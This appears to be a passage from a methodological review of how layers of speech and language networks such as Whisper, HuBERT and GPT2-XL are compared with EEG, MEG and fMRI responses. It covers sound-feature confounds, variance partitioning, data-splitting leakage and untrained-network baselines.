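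Their recordings from the superior temporal gyrus suggest one way EEG results could peak at an early layer. At 83 electrodes the response lasted through the sentence, and layer 10 predicted it best. At 61 others the response was mainly a short burst at the start, and layer 5 predicted it best. If such bursts dominated the Danish EEG, an average over the scalp could also peak at an early layer. Nobody has tested this, and at the electrodes with short bursts, layer 5 was significantly better than layer 1 only.

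The best layer can differ between studies even when they use the same network. With the six-layer Whisper, Ciferri and colleagues found the best predictions at layer 4, while Anderson and colleagues' EEG study found them at layer 6. In Ciferri and colleagues' analysis, with patients as the unit of analysis, layer 4 predicted better than layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, but not layer 5. Unlike the EEG study, they gave Whisper only 2.2 seconds of sound around each word and predicted the brain signal with a small recurrent network instead of a linear regression. They also predicted activity above 70 Hz, which the EEG study filtered out. Any of these differences could have changed which layer predicted best.

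The two listeners in the MEG study had different best layers, although the stories and the analysis were the same. The score averaged over sensors was highest at layer 12 for one listener (0.067) and at layer 7 for the other (0.095). Two people are too few to show how common such differences are, but an average over listeners can hide them.

A small change in the experiment can also remove the match between the network and the EEG. Luo and colleagues played 16 speech clips mixed with noise from roads and playgrounds, and showed a video that either matched the noise or did not. They measured how much each layer's activations differed between every pair of clips, did the same for the EEG, and correlated the two sets of differences. When the video matched the noise, the similarity was significant at all layers and rose up to layer 11. When it did not, only layer 1 of the original network showed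 a significant similarity, and no layer did after further training on noisy speech.

### One reader's EEG and two different rankings

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, found both an early and a late peak using one person's EEG. The participant read about 250,000 words of stories and articles, shown on a screen one word at a time. The language model Llama-3.1-8B processed the same text. It has 32 layers, or 33 with the input embedding, which the researchers counted as layer 0.

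They predicted in the opposite direction from the speech studies, training a decoder for each layer to estimate that layer's activations for a word from half a second of EEG. They then ranked candidate words by how well each word's actual activations matched the estimate.

The word-level score is how often the decoder ranked the correct word among its top ten candidates, minus the rate expected by chance. The candidates, usually 250 to 300 different words, all came from the same stretch of text. The score was 10.1 percentage points at layer 0, peaked at 11.8 at layer 1, and then fell steadily to 7.6 at layer 32. A decoder that could also use the EEG from earlier words peaked at layer 2, with 16.8 points.

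For the passage-level score, the researchers replaced the estimate for each word with the estimate for another word, chosen at random from the same recording run of about 600 words. They now drew the candidates from many different runs. Because the replacement came from the EEG response to a different word, it could succeed only through something the words of a run have in common. This score rose from 1.0 point at layer 0 to 7.2 points at layer 32.

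The two rankings are consistent with how the language model processes text. At layer 0, a word has the same activations wherever it appears, so those activations carry no context. Each later layer mixes in information from the preceding words, which makes the passage easier to recognize and the word itself harder to pick out. Rare words complicate this explanation, because the simpler decoder did best on them at layer 15 and the decoder that used earlier EEG did best on them at layer 8.

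A score that rewards recognizing both the word and the passage can peak at yet another layer. Marquardt and colleagues computed such a score by drawing candidates from many runs but keeping each word's own estimate, and the decoder with access to earlier EEG did best at layer 9. Someone who saw only these scores would have concluded that middle layers match the brain best.

Words from the same passage have similar activations, so a decoder that recognized only words would also score somewhat above chance on the passage-level test. This could explain the real decoder's passage-level score. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a word-only decoder by adding noise to the correct activations until its word-level score matched the real decoder's. Beyond layer 0, the simulated decoder gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points on the passage-level test, compared with 3.8 to 7.2 for the real one.

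The recording session could also explain the result. The participant read the texts in order, so the decoder might have relied on how the cap was sitting that day instead of what the text was about. To check this, the researchers used estimates from runs a little earlier or later in the text. Estimates from a different session preserved about three quarters as much of the score as those from the same session, so most of the effect depends on the text rather than the session.

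The results come from a single reader. Marquardt and colleagues also used the same held-out data to decide when to stop training each decoder and to score it, which inflates the scores, though they consider the order of the layers reliable. They varied the typography at random but could not rule out every visual difference between passages. Still, the word-level and passage-level rankings used the same EEG and the same network, so the highest-scoring layer must differ between them because the two scores measure different things.

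### Why depth is not a common scale

Even if two speech networks both predict brain responses best at layer 9 of 12, they may match the brain at different stages of processing, because what a layer does depends on the training task.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, found that wav2vec 2.0's activations become less similar to the network's input through the layers, then more similar again in the last ones. Information about phonemes becomes prominent first, followed by word identity and word meaning, and this order reverses in the last layers. The return toward the input fits the training task, in which the network's output is used to identify a masked slice of sound.

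The 2022 study extended the analysis to 11 networks. Pasad and colleagues compared each layer's activations with phonemes, words and the sound itself using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The return toward the input was strong in wav2vec 2.0 and weaker in HuBERT, whose final training targets come from a middle layer instead of the raw sound features. Information about phonemes and words peaked in the middle of wav2vec 2.0 but closer to the end of HuBERT. Activations changed little from layer to layer in networks with random weights, so the architecture alone does not produce these patterns.

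The 2021 study also shows that the pattern can change while the architecture stays the same. After further training to transcribe speech, the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 no longer reverted to resembling the input sound and became better at encoding word identity, so the same layer number corresponded to a different stage of processing than before.

The last layer of Whisper's encoder feeds a decoder that writes words, so the encoder has no masked sounds to restore. Anderson and colleagues therefore assumed that its layers become more linguistic all the way to the end, and they found some support for this. They added activations from GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, to the regression for each layer. This improved predictions from the early layers but not from the last two, and the rank correlation between score and depth dropped to 0.14, which was not significantly different from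 zero. The last layers apparently already contained the information from GPT-2 that was useful for prediction.

This helps explain why, in their study, wav2vec 2.0 peaked at layer 7, HuBERT at layer 9 and Whisper at layer 12. One would expect the models' information about words to peak in the same order. The EEG may have matched similar information in each model, at a different depth.

The same reasoning may also help explain the steep decline in the Danish-trained HuBERT. Its training targets were clusters of acoustic features, and its last layers may have specialized in these clusters. But a return to acoustic information would not fully explain the low score at layer 12, because the MFCC features used to form the clusters predicted the same EEG more than twice as well as layer 12 did. The shortage of training data remains at least as likely a cause.

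### The case for shared stages of processing

Many researchers in this field think that the match between layers and brain responses reflects a deeper similarity. Li and colleagues say their results reveal "convergence between DNN [deep neural network] model representations and the biological auditory pathway". Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* that the order of Whisper's processing steps matches the order in which the cortex processes speech and language.

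The argument for this view is that the task limits the possible solutions. Brains and speech networks both have to recognize the same words across different voices, speeds and accents. If only some intermediate steps work well, evolution and learning could lead the brain to steps similar to those a network develops in training. Tuckute and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this idea. Networks trained to recognize speech in background noise predicted brain responses better than those trained on quiet speech, possibly because human hearing also has to cope with noise. However, some advanced networks predicted brain responses poorly, so good performance on an audio task does not guarantee a match.

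The most direct evidence on shared stages comes from comparing brain regions. Using HuBERT, Vaidya and colleagues found that lower layers were relatively better at predicting responses in primary auditory cortex, while upper-middle layers were relatively better for the angular gyrus and precuneus, which earlier research associates with meaning. An overall advantage for some layers cannot explain this difference, because the researchers removed each layer's average performance before comparing regions.

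Goldstein and colleagues found a similar division using electrodes in four patients to record brain activity during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They compared how well Whisper's acoustic input, the last layer of its encoder and the upper layers of its decoder predicted this activity. The encoder did better in areas for hearing and moving the mouth, and the decoder did better in areas associated with language. The timing also fits the account, since the match with the encoder came before the match with the decoder when patients listened and after it when they spoke. A general difference in how well the two parts of Whisper predict brain activity would not produce this reversal.

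Li and colleagues tried to look beyond the prediction scores by examining HuBERT's attention, which determines how much each slice of sound draws on the others. Deeper layers drew more on the preceding phonemes and syllables, and layers that did so more strongly also predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus better. This relationship appeared when people heard their native language but not the foreign one. A network with random weights did not show the same attention pattern.

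The correlation between attention and prediction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers only 12 layers. Both quantities tend to increase with depth, so anything else that increases with depth would also correlate with the prediction score. The comparison between native and foreign speech makes the researchers' account more plausible, but it does not separate attention to syllables from other changes training produces in the later layers.

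Primary auditory cortex does not fit the sequence well. Li and colleagues found that all of HuBERT's transformer layers predicted its responses about equally well, and none did significantly better than acoustic and phonetic features. Their recordings also show areas with a mixture of simple and complex information, and they reject a strict division of labor in which one area handles phonemes, the next syllables and the next words. HuBERT's late layers likewise retain information about pitch and loudness, so the stages shared by the brain and the model would be gradual shifts in emphasis.

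Luo and colleagues offer support from EEG, though some of it is indirect. They estimated how each listener's brain responds to loudness, word onsets and how unexpected each word was, then simulated a response to each feature on its own. Shallow layers resembled the simulated responses to loudness, while deep layers resembled those to word onsets and unexpected words. But a simulated response to loudness is the loudness curve passed through a fitted filter, so its resemblance to shallow layers could mainly reflect how much information about loudness those layers contain.

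When Anderson and colleagues examined the EEG electrodes separately, Whisper's layer 6 predicted every one of them best, and earlier layers predicted much the same electrodes less accurately. EEG resolves timing better than location, so researchers could rank the layers separately at each delay after a sound. Using cortical electrodes, Ciferri and colleagues found that Whisper's early layers predicted responses best around the start of a word, and its middle layers predicted them best afterward. A similar shift in EEG would be more direct evidence that Whisper and the brain share processing stages than a single score per layer, if the shift remained after accounting for loudness and other simple sound features.

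## Separating sound features from what deeper layers add

When a speaker begins a new syllable, the voice gets louder, a new phoneme (speech sound) starts, and often a new word starts. Loudness, increases in loudness, phonemes and word onsets are therefore correlated, and any layer whose activations follow one of them partly follows the others. This means a layer can predict EEG through a feature that the brain does not respond to.

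Suppose a listener's brain responds only to loudness, and loudness correlates with the EEG at 0.05. If a second feature marks word onsets and correlates with loudness at 0.8, it will correlate with the EEG at 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, even though this brain does not respond to words.

The same problem affects features that researchers treat as separate levels of language. Luo and colleagues simulated separate responses to word onsets and to unexpected words. They built both from spikes that occurred at the same moments and differed only in height. Some of the resemblance between deep layers and the response to unexpected words could therefore come from word timing alone.

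### Why scalp EEG may favor sound

A scalp electrode picks up a response only if many neurons produce it at about the same time, and a TRF finds it only if it follows the stimulus at a consistent delay. Responses to changes in loudness meet both conditions well. The response to a word's meaning may come earlier or later depending on how quickly the listener recognizes the word, so a TRF, which uses fixed lags, would blur it.

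*General Auditory and Speech-Specific Contributions to Cortical Envelope Tracking* reports an experiment with chimeras, artificial sounds that decouple the rise and fall of loudness from the speech content. Brain responses followed the loudness strongly, and more closely when the speech was easier to understand. The researchers concluded that general auditory processing accounts for a large part of the response and that neurons tuned to speech also contribute.

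In *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, Daube, Ince and Gross (2019) looked for the parts of the MEG signal that repeated when 24 people heard the same chapter twice. One location in each hemisphere's auditory cortex captured most of the repeatable signal. MEG blurs neighboring sources together, so this result doesn't rule out responses elsewhere in the brain. The listeners may also have paid less attention the second time, which would favor responses to sound.

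fMRI can separate some of what EEG mixes. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* reports that the sound's power spectrum best predicted the innermost part of auditory cortex, while the number of phonemes best predicted areas farther out. At the scalp, the responses of these neighboring areas add up.

An invented example shows how this could make an early layer the better predictor. Suppose responses to sound make up 0.30% of the variance in the EEG, responses to words make up 0.10%, and the two are uncorrelated. An early layer captures all of the sound response and none of the word response. A late layer captures half of the sound response and all of the word response. The early layer then explains 0.30% of the variance and the late layer 0.25%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.055 and 0.050. These are almost exactly the scores of layers 5 and 12 in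 the two-talker study. With the same network and the same brain, the late layer would predict better at an electrode over a region where the word response is larger.

EEG picks up more than responses to sound. Anderson and colleagues found that the unexpectedness of words improved their predictions at electrodes over the center and back of the head, even after they had accounted for loudness and Whisper's last layer. EEG's bias toward sound is only partial, and an early peak in EEG could reflect the recording method, the brain, or both.

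### Nested comparison and variance partitioning

To find out what a layer adds to simple sound features, a researcher fits one model with the sound features alone and another with both the sound features and the layer. This is a nested comparison, because the larger model contains the smaller one. The larger model's improvement over the smaller one cannot come from anything the sound features already predict.

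Variance partitioning turns this comparison into quantities. For two sets of features, A and B, with r² standing for the squared prediction score on held-out data:

unique(A) = r²(A and B) − r²(B)

unique(B) = r²(A and B) − r²(A)

shared = r²(A) + r²(B) − r²(A and B)

Scores have to be squared first because variance adds up and correlations do not. In Anderson and colleagues' single-talker recordings, adding Whisper's layer 6 to loudness and its increases raised the score from 0.041 to 0.056. The unique part for Whisper is therefore

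0.056² − 0.041² = 0.00314 − 0.00168 = 0.00146

or about 0.15% of the variance in the EEG, nearly half of what the joint model explains. Researchers sometimes report the square root, here 0.038, to return to the scale of a correlation. That makes unique parts look larger, and the square roots no longer add up to the total.

The same arithmetic can compare two networks. On these recordings, the best layers of the 12-layer Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.057 and 0.055 separately and 0.060 together.

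| Part | Calculation | Variance in the EEG | Share of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.057² + 0.055² − 0.060² | 0.27% | 74% |
| Unique to Whisper | 0.060² − 0.055² | 0.06% | 16% |
| Unique to wav2vec 2.0 | 0.060² − 0.057² | 0.04% | 10% |

Anderson and colleagues report about 75%, 15% and 9%, and the small differences come from rounding. So most of what the two networks predict is the same, although one was trained on transcripts and the other on sound alone. This comparison did not include the sound features, so the shared part could be loudness, words or anything else that both networks represent.

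In a nested comparison on Anderson and colleagues' two-talker recordings, adding layers 4 to 6 of Whisper to loudness and its increases improved EEG prediction for the attended story. The earlier layers predicted the EEG on their own but added nothing detectable to those two features, which a fixed formula computes from the sound. Alickovic and colleagues did not combine layers with acoustic features, so we cannot tell how much of layer 5's score of 0.054 comes from loudness.

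### A direct test of early against late layers

To test whether early layers really contain more of what predicts EEG, a researcher would fit a joint model of an early and a late layer and compare it with each layer alone. The difference between their unique parts is fixed in advance:

unique(early) − unique(late) = r²(early) − r²(late)

The joint model therefore cannot reverse the ranking. What it can show is whether the late layer has anything to add.

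In the invented example, the early and late layers together would explain 0.40% of the variance. The late layer's unique part would be 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10%, and the early layer's would be 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15%. If the late layer instead had no information about words and kept only five sixths of the sound response, its own score would still be 0.25%, but the joint model would explain only 0.30%, and the late layer's unique part would be zero. Both cases have the same layer profile, but only the first is evidence that deeper processing matters.

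A second comparison would add loudness, increases in loudness and a spectrogram to all three models. If the early layer's unique contribution then disappeared, its advantage would come from sound features that can be computed without a network.

No EEG study appears to have carried out this test successfully. Alickovic and colleagues scored each layer on its own. Shapovalenko and Auster (2025), in *Aligning Brain Signals with Multimodal Speech and Vision Embeddings*, came closer by adding layers to a regression one after another, first from wav2vec 2.0 and then from CLIP, a network that links text to images. For the listener whose results they show, the fit to the training data improved, but R² on held-out data fell from −0.03 to −0.34. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than a constant guess, so these scores cannot be divided into meaningful parts.

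The design works with EEG. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) reports that a joint model of a vision network and a language model predicted EEG responses to images. Subtracting one network's score from the joint model's score gave the other network's unique contribution.

The nearest test with speech used electrodes on and in the brain. For each of three speech networks, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, combined layer 0 with the network's best layer, which was always a late one. Adding layer 0 raised the score from 0.073 to 0.075 for Whisper, from 0.069 to 0.072 for HuBERT, and from 0.073 to 0.074 for WavLM, a network similar to HuBERT. The earliest layer's unique part was less than a tenth of what the joint model explained. These recordings captured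 activity between 70 and 200 Hz, far above the range of the EEG studies, so the result may not apply to scalp recordings.

### How far simple sound features go

Daube and colleagues started from an earlier finding that phoneme-based features improve predictions of brain responses. These features describe how a speaker produces each phoneme, for example with the lips closed or the vocal cords vibrating. Many researchers took the improvement as evidence that the brain responses reflect speech sounds as categories.

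The researchers played a 55-minute story to the 24 listeners and predicted their MEG from a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band over time. They then added other features to see how much the correlation rose. One added feature marked when each phoneme began, but not which phoneme it was. Another contained only the increases in energy in each frequency band. They repeated most of the analysis on public EEG recordings from 13 people.

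| Added to the spectrogram | Gain in MEG | Gain in EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme onsets only | 0.008 | No worse than phoneme features |
| Phoneme features | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Increases in energy | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Increases in energy and phoneme features | 0.018 | 0.009 |

(The last two rows add up differences that Daube and colleagues report separately.)

Phoneme onsets gave most of the gain, so the identity of the phonemes hardly mattered. Increases in energy did better still, and adding phoneme features to them barely improved the predictions. Daube and colleagues also divided the predictions into shared and unique parts, using a method that is not limited to linear relations. In MEG, the predictions from increases in energy contained about 99% of the information in the phoneme model's predictions, and the remaining 1% or so was indistinguishable from zero.

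Khalighinejad, Cruzatto da Silva and Mesgarani (2017), in *Dynamic Encoding of Acoustic Features in Neural Responses to Continuous Speech*, found that EEG responses differ between categories of phonemes. Daube and colleagues replaced the recorded signal with one that a model predicted from loudness alone, then tried to identify the phoneme category from it. The predicted signal contained all the information about four categories that they could find in the recorded one. Responses to vowels and to plosives such as "p" and "t" can therefore differ simply because the two have different loudness curves.

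Daube and colleagues acknowledge that another analysis might still find a contribution unique to phonemes. Their results also depended on how they computed the spectrogram. When they used a version that did not compress large differences in energy the way human hearing does, scores were generally lower and the pattern across features changed. If the simplest model in a nested comparison uses poorly chosen sound features, a layer can therefore appear to add information that a better formula for those features would have supplied.

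### Removing features from the activations

Instead of adding sound features to the regression, a researcher can remove them from the layer. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, first predicted each activation from low-level features such as a spectrogram, the number of phonemes and the number of letters. They subtracted the prediction and used what remained to predict fMRI responses:

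remaining activations = original activations − (low-level features × fitted weights)

With ordinary least squares and the same data and lags throughout, the variance that the remaining activations explain equals unique(layer). In practice, the two methods differ because of penalties and held-out data.

The recordings came from six people who both read and listened to the same stories. Oota and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and three models trained on text. Before the removal, the speech models predicted responses in both auditory cortex and regions associated with language. Afterward, their predictions fell to chance in the language regions but stayed well above chance in auditory cortex. The text models kept most of their predictive power in the language regions and lost almost all of it in auditory cortex.

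Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack the information about meaning that these language regions process. This conclusion is stronger than the method supports, because removing a feature also removes everything that correlates with it, including any information about meaning that varies with word length or the number of phonemes. The main results also average over layers, which could mask a contribution from the last few.

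Shimizu and colleagues tested the claim with larger networks. They described the meaning of each word by having GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about it, and accounted for sound, phonemes and grammar. In a frontal region associated with word meaning, the speech networks captured about 40% of the variance that only these answers had explained. The share grew with the size of the network and the amount of preceding speech it received. Shimizu and colleagues point out that Oota and colleagues used middle layers of a small Whisper model, and their own tests also found little information about meaning there. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the networks and layers tested.

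### Replacing activations with readable features

In the same study, Shimizu and colleagues measured how much of a network's success at predicting brain responses could be explained without the network. They used recordings from nine patients who heard a half-hour podcast, and built six sets of features that a person can interpret. Three described sound, and the others described phonemes, grammar and meaning. Together these sets accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the earliest layers explained and more than 75% of what the last layers explained. Most of the late layers' success therefore comes from properties that researchers can already name. The results don't show that it comes from sound, since half of the sets concern language.

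HuBERT's layer 0 captured 90% of the variance that the spectrogram explained, but this share fell to 61% in later layers. The share of the variance explained by phonemes rose to 95% in the middle and later layers, and the shares for grammar and meaning peaked later still. Some of what a deeper layer gains therefore replaces information about sound that it has lost, which a single score per layer does not show.

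Adding the readable features to the best layer raised Whisper's score from 0.073 to 0.085. Adding a similar number of activations from another layer or network helped far less, so the number of features does not explain the gain.

*Back to the Feature* applies a different approach to language models and brain-surface recordings. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selects the features that predict brain activity. The selected features differed between a temporal and a frontal region, and between activity before and after a word began. Analyzing the original activations had suggested that the regions were much alike. The researchers attribute this to single activations that mix several unrelated concepts.

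*Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recognizes that shared confounds can inflate the similarity between EEG and audio language models. To address this, it averages the squared correlations between sound and EEG, EEG and model, and sound and model. This average includes agreement with the sound but does not remove the sound's influence. For example, if the three correlations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the average of their squares is 0.15. Yet the correlation between EEG and model is exactly what sound alone would produce (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so the partial correlation controlling for sound is zero.

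### What partitioning cannot separate

Variance that both sets of features explain can't be attributed to either one alone. If loudness and word onsets explain the same 0.2% of the variance, the brain may respond to one, the other or both. Recording responses to a larger amount of natural speech gives a more precise estimate of this shared variance but doesn't show which feature the brain responds to, because the two are correlated in speech itself. Chimeras and other artificial sounds can remove the correlation, but they make listening less natural.

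Even a unique part can be misleading if the researcher measures a feature imperfectly. Suppose the brain responds only to perceived loudness. The researcher's formula for loudness correlates with perceived loudness at 0.9, a layer's activations correlate with it at 0.8, and their errors are independent. The joint model then explains about 86% of the variance that perceived loudness could explain, compared with 81% for the formula alone. The layer has a unique part of 5 percentage points, although loudness is the only relevant information it contains.

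Unique parts can also be negative, since extra features can lower a score on held-out data. In one control analysis, Anderson and colleagues shuffled Whisper's activations over the whole recording and combined them with the loudness features and the unexpectedness of words. This model scored 0.038, less than the 0.041 of the loudness features alone. Subtracting the squares gives −0.02% of the variance, which is impossible as an amount of information but a normal result of overfitting. The shared part can be negative too, when two sets of features together predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone.

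Many researchers set negative values to zero, which biases averages upward. If the unique parts at four electrodes are 0.02%, −0.02%, 0.01% and −0.01%, their average is zero, but it rises to 0.0075% when the negative values are set to zero. A test of whether a layer adds anything should therefore use the original differences, with one value per listener. Anderson and colleagues did this by comparing each listener's scores with and without Whisper, and set negative values to zero only for their scalp maps.

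## Checking that the ranking does not come from the analysis

The analysis itself can produce a misleading layer profile, even after a researcher accounts for loudness and other sound features. With the same network and recordings, the best layer can depend on how the researcher splits the data, condenses the activations or measures their match to the brain responses. In the clearest example, from brain scans of people reading, splitting the data differently was enough to reverse the ranking of the layers.

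### Neighboring samples in the training and test data

A signal is autocorrelated when its values at nearby moments resemble each other. Suppose each sample of a brain recording correlates with the next at 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step. Predicting each sample by copying the one before it would then score 0.9 without using any information about the stimulus. Copying the sample 50 steps earlier would score only about 0.005.

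Researchers can split the data by assigning samples to the training and test sets at random (a shuffled split) or by holding out whole stretches of consecutive samples for testing (a contiguous split). In a shuffled split, most test samples have close neighbors in the training data.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on public fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. In one experiment, nine people read 384 sentences in 96 passages; in the other, six people read 243 sentences in 72 passages. The researchers predicted the responses from each layer of GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers.

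The early and late layers predicted best and the middle layers worst with shuffled splits, but the middle layers predicted best with contiguous splits. Layers that did well with one kind of split tended to do badly with the other (the correlation between the two profiles was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second).

To find out what the shuffled scores measured, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no language. It gives each sentence its own column and then spreads some of the value to neighboring sentences in the same passage. For a passage of three sentences, the result could look like this:

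| Sentence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If a researcher fits a regression on sentences 1 and 3 of a passage, its prediction for sentence 2 will be a blend of the responses to those two sentences. If the researcher holds out the whole passage, the columns that are nonzero only in that passage contain only zeros during fitting, so the regression learns nothing from them.

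With shuffled splits, this predictor outscored GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Feghhi and colleagues calculated these percentages with variance partitioning, counting everything GPT2-XL explained except the variance that only GPT2-XL explained.

Sentences from the same passage usually concern the same topic, so the predictor partly follows their content as well. With a shuffled split, a researcher cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of coming from the same passage. These percentages therefore do not show how much of the prediction is due to language and how much is not.

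Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalyzed these recordings and the two other data sets from the 2024 paper. One brain sample often covers several tokens, so they condensed the activations in three ways, by taking the last token's activations, the mean over all tokens or the sum. The table shows the correlation between the profile from shuffled splits and the profile from contiguous splits.

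| Recordings | Last token | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Cortical electrodes, reading single sentences | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

The electrode recordings were less sensitive to the split, possibly because they are less autocorrelated than fMRI, but the peak still moved from the later middle layers to the earlier middle layers when the researchers switched to contiguous splits. For the stories, the sign of the correlation depended on how the researchers condensed the activations. The stories row deserves little weight, though, because GPT2-XL did not reliably predict any of the 60 brain regions with contiguous splits in the 2024 analysis of the same recordings. Its profile may therefore be mostly noise.

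The same error can occur with EEG. With the filter and sampling rate of the two-talker study, neighboring samples would correlate at about 0.93 if the signal had equal power at all the frequencies the filter passes. Holding out whole one-minute trials would avoid the problem, but Alickovic and colleagues do not report how they divided their data.

A researcher can check for this kind of leakage by running a predictor like the one above through the same pipeline, where it should score zero. Speech models need extra care at the borders between training and test data, because with lags of up to 300 milliseconds, the first test samples depend on sound from the training stretch. A network with 30 seconds of context extends this dependence much further into the test data. Leaving a gap between the stretches, or restarting the network's context at each border, prevents this.

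### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, but this was clearly stated in only one of them. The most influential, by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, reported that language models that predict the next word better also predict brain responses better. With contiguous splits, this relationship disappeared among models that take context into account. But of 28 studies of other recordings that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one used shuffled splits.

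Nastase (2025), in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. The review lists several research groups that had always used contiguous splits, including the one behind Goldstein and colleagues' study of everyday conversation. It also notes that larger studies with longer, more natural stories did find the relationship with next-word prediction.

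Nastase also considered the three data sets unusual. Each comes from ten or fewer people, and two consist of isolated sentences or short passages. The analysis covered only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Such areas may stay active throughout a sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to predict.

The published paper is more cautious than the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The preprint's abstract attributed the interesting connections in these data sets largely to fragile methods and confounds. The published paper says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way and that many studies avoid the errors. Anyone judging a layer profile therefore needs to check how that study split its data.

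The review also found a subtler leak. The preprint standardized each feature using its mean and spread over the whole recording, which let information from the test data into the training data. The published version calculates the mean and spread from the training data alone.

### What an untrained network already predicts

Language models with random weights sometimes predict brain responses surprisingly well. Feghhi and colleagues found that, in recordings of people reading passages, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment, and for all of it in the second. This is a simpler explanation for these recordings than the one some researchers had proposed, which is that the transformer architecture itself makes a network's processing more brain-like.

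A network with random weights can encode sentence length. Its feed-forward step includes a nonlinear function that turns numbers averaging zero into numbers with a positive average. Because the researchers summed the activations over each sentence, the total grows with the number of tokens. A component that averages 0.3 per token will reach 3 after ten tokens and 6 after twenty.

GPT2-XL encodes position by adding one list of numbers to the first token of a text, another to the second, and so on. Even if these lists are random, they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position in different passages get similar activations.

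Feghhi and colleagues gave the network random weights ten times and, every time, found the layer that best predicted brain responses in each of two experiments. The best layer was the input embedding or one of the first two layers in 18 of the 20 cases. An early peak can therefore appear in an untrained network. The trained network peaked much later in the same recordings, at layer 21 in one experiment and layer 16 in the other.

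Training does not remove the influence of these simple features. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words, plus word embeddings that ignore context in the case of the passages, accounted for more than 80% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in each of the three data sets. Position may still reflect language processing, because activity in the electrode recordings builds up over a sentence, and earlier research had linked this buildup to readers assembling the sentence's meaning.

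Speech networks need their own baseline because the number of words in a written sentence has no direct counterpart in audio. To interpret an early peak in HuBERT, a researcher could run a copy with random weights on the same recordings and plot both profiles. Pasad and colleagues found that activations change little from layer to layer in untrained networks, so the copy's profile should be fairly flat. If it had the same early peak anyway, the peak would not be evidence of anything HuBERT had learned.

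Random weights also change the size and spread of the activations, which can affect the regression. A stricter baseline shuffles the trained weights within each layer. This preserves their distribution but destroys what the network learned.

### Layers with more dimensions

A layer may also predict better because its activations vary in more independent directions. Researchers call the number of directions that matter the effective dimensionality. One common formula uses the variance of each principal component:

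effective dimensionality = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

If a layer has three components with variances of 8, 1 and 1, the result is 100 / 66, or about 1.5. If the three variances are equal, it is 3.

The more directions a layer's activations vary in, the more signals a weighted sum of them can approximate. Scoring on held-out data removes chance fits but not this advantage. For example, if the brain responds to loudness, a layer with many directions is more likely to have a weighted sum that tracks loudness, whatever the layer does in the network. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) cite a study that linked higher effective dimensionality to better predictions of visual cortex, and two others that present a different view.

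One reply to this argument comes from Parra (2026), *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, which found that language models' activations still correlated with fMRI responses after the number of dimensions was reduced. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which richness alone would not explain. But they depended on the models having information about word position, so position could still be a confound. The ranking of the layers can also change even when the correlations survive the reduction.

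Layers can still differ in dimensionality and in how much of their variance is kept after each is reduced to the same number of principal components. The two layers in the example above both have three components, but one has twice the effective dimensionality of the other. Ten components might keep 95% of the variance in one layer and only 60% in another, and the discarded variance could be what predicts the EEG. Repeating the analysis for every layer with 10, 20, 40 and more components would show whether the ranking depends on the number of components.

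The regression penalty can favor some layers for a similar reason. Compared with an unpenalized regression, ridge regression multiplies the weight of each principal component by

s / (s + λ)

where s is the component's sum of squares in the training data. With λ at 100, a component with a sum of squares of 900 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with a sum of 10 keeps 9%. Suppose two layers contain the same information about loudness, but one has it in a strong component and the other in a weak one. The second layer will probably score lower, although nothing is missing from it.

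Hadidi and colleagues compared ridge regression with ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. For the passages, they had 1,600 activations per layer and at most 384 sentences. With fewer sentences than activations, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and their software returned the set with the smallest weights. On contiguous splits, ridge regression improved GPT2-XL's scores in every version of the analysis.

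A researcher should tune the penalty λ separately for each layer, within the training data, as Crosse and colleagues do for their feature sets. If the chosen value is at the edge of the range tried, the range was too narrow for that layer. When a regression combines a large set of features with a small one, a single penalty can suppress the small set. Feghhi and colleagues addressed this with banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty.

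### One model with three best layers

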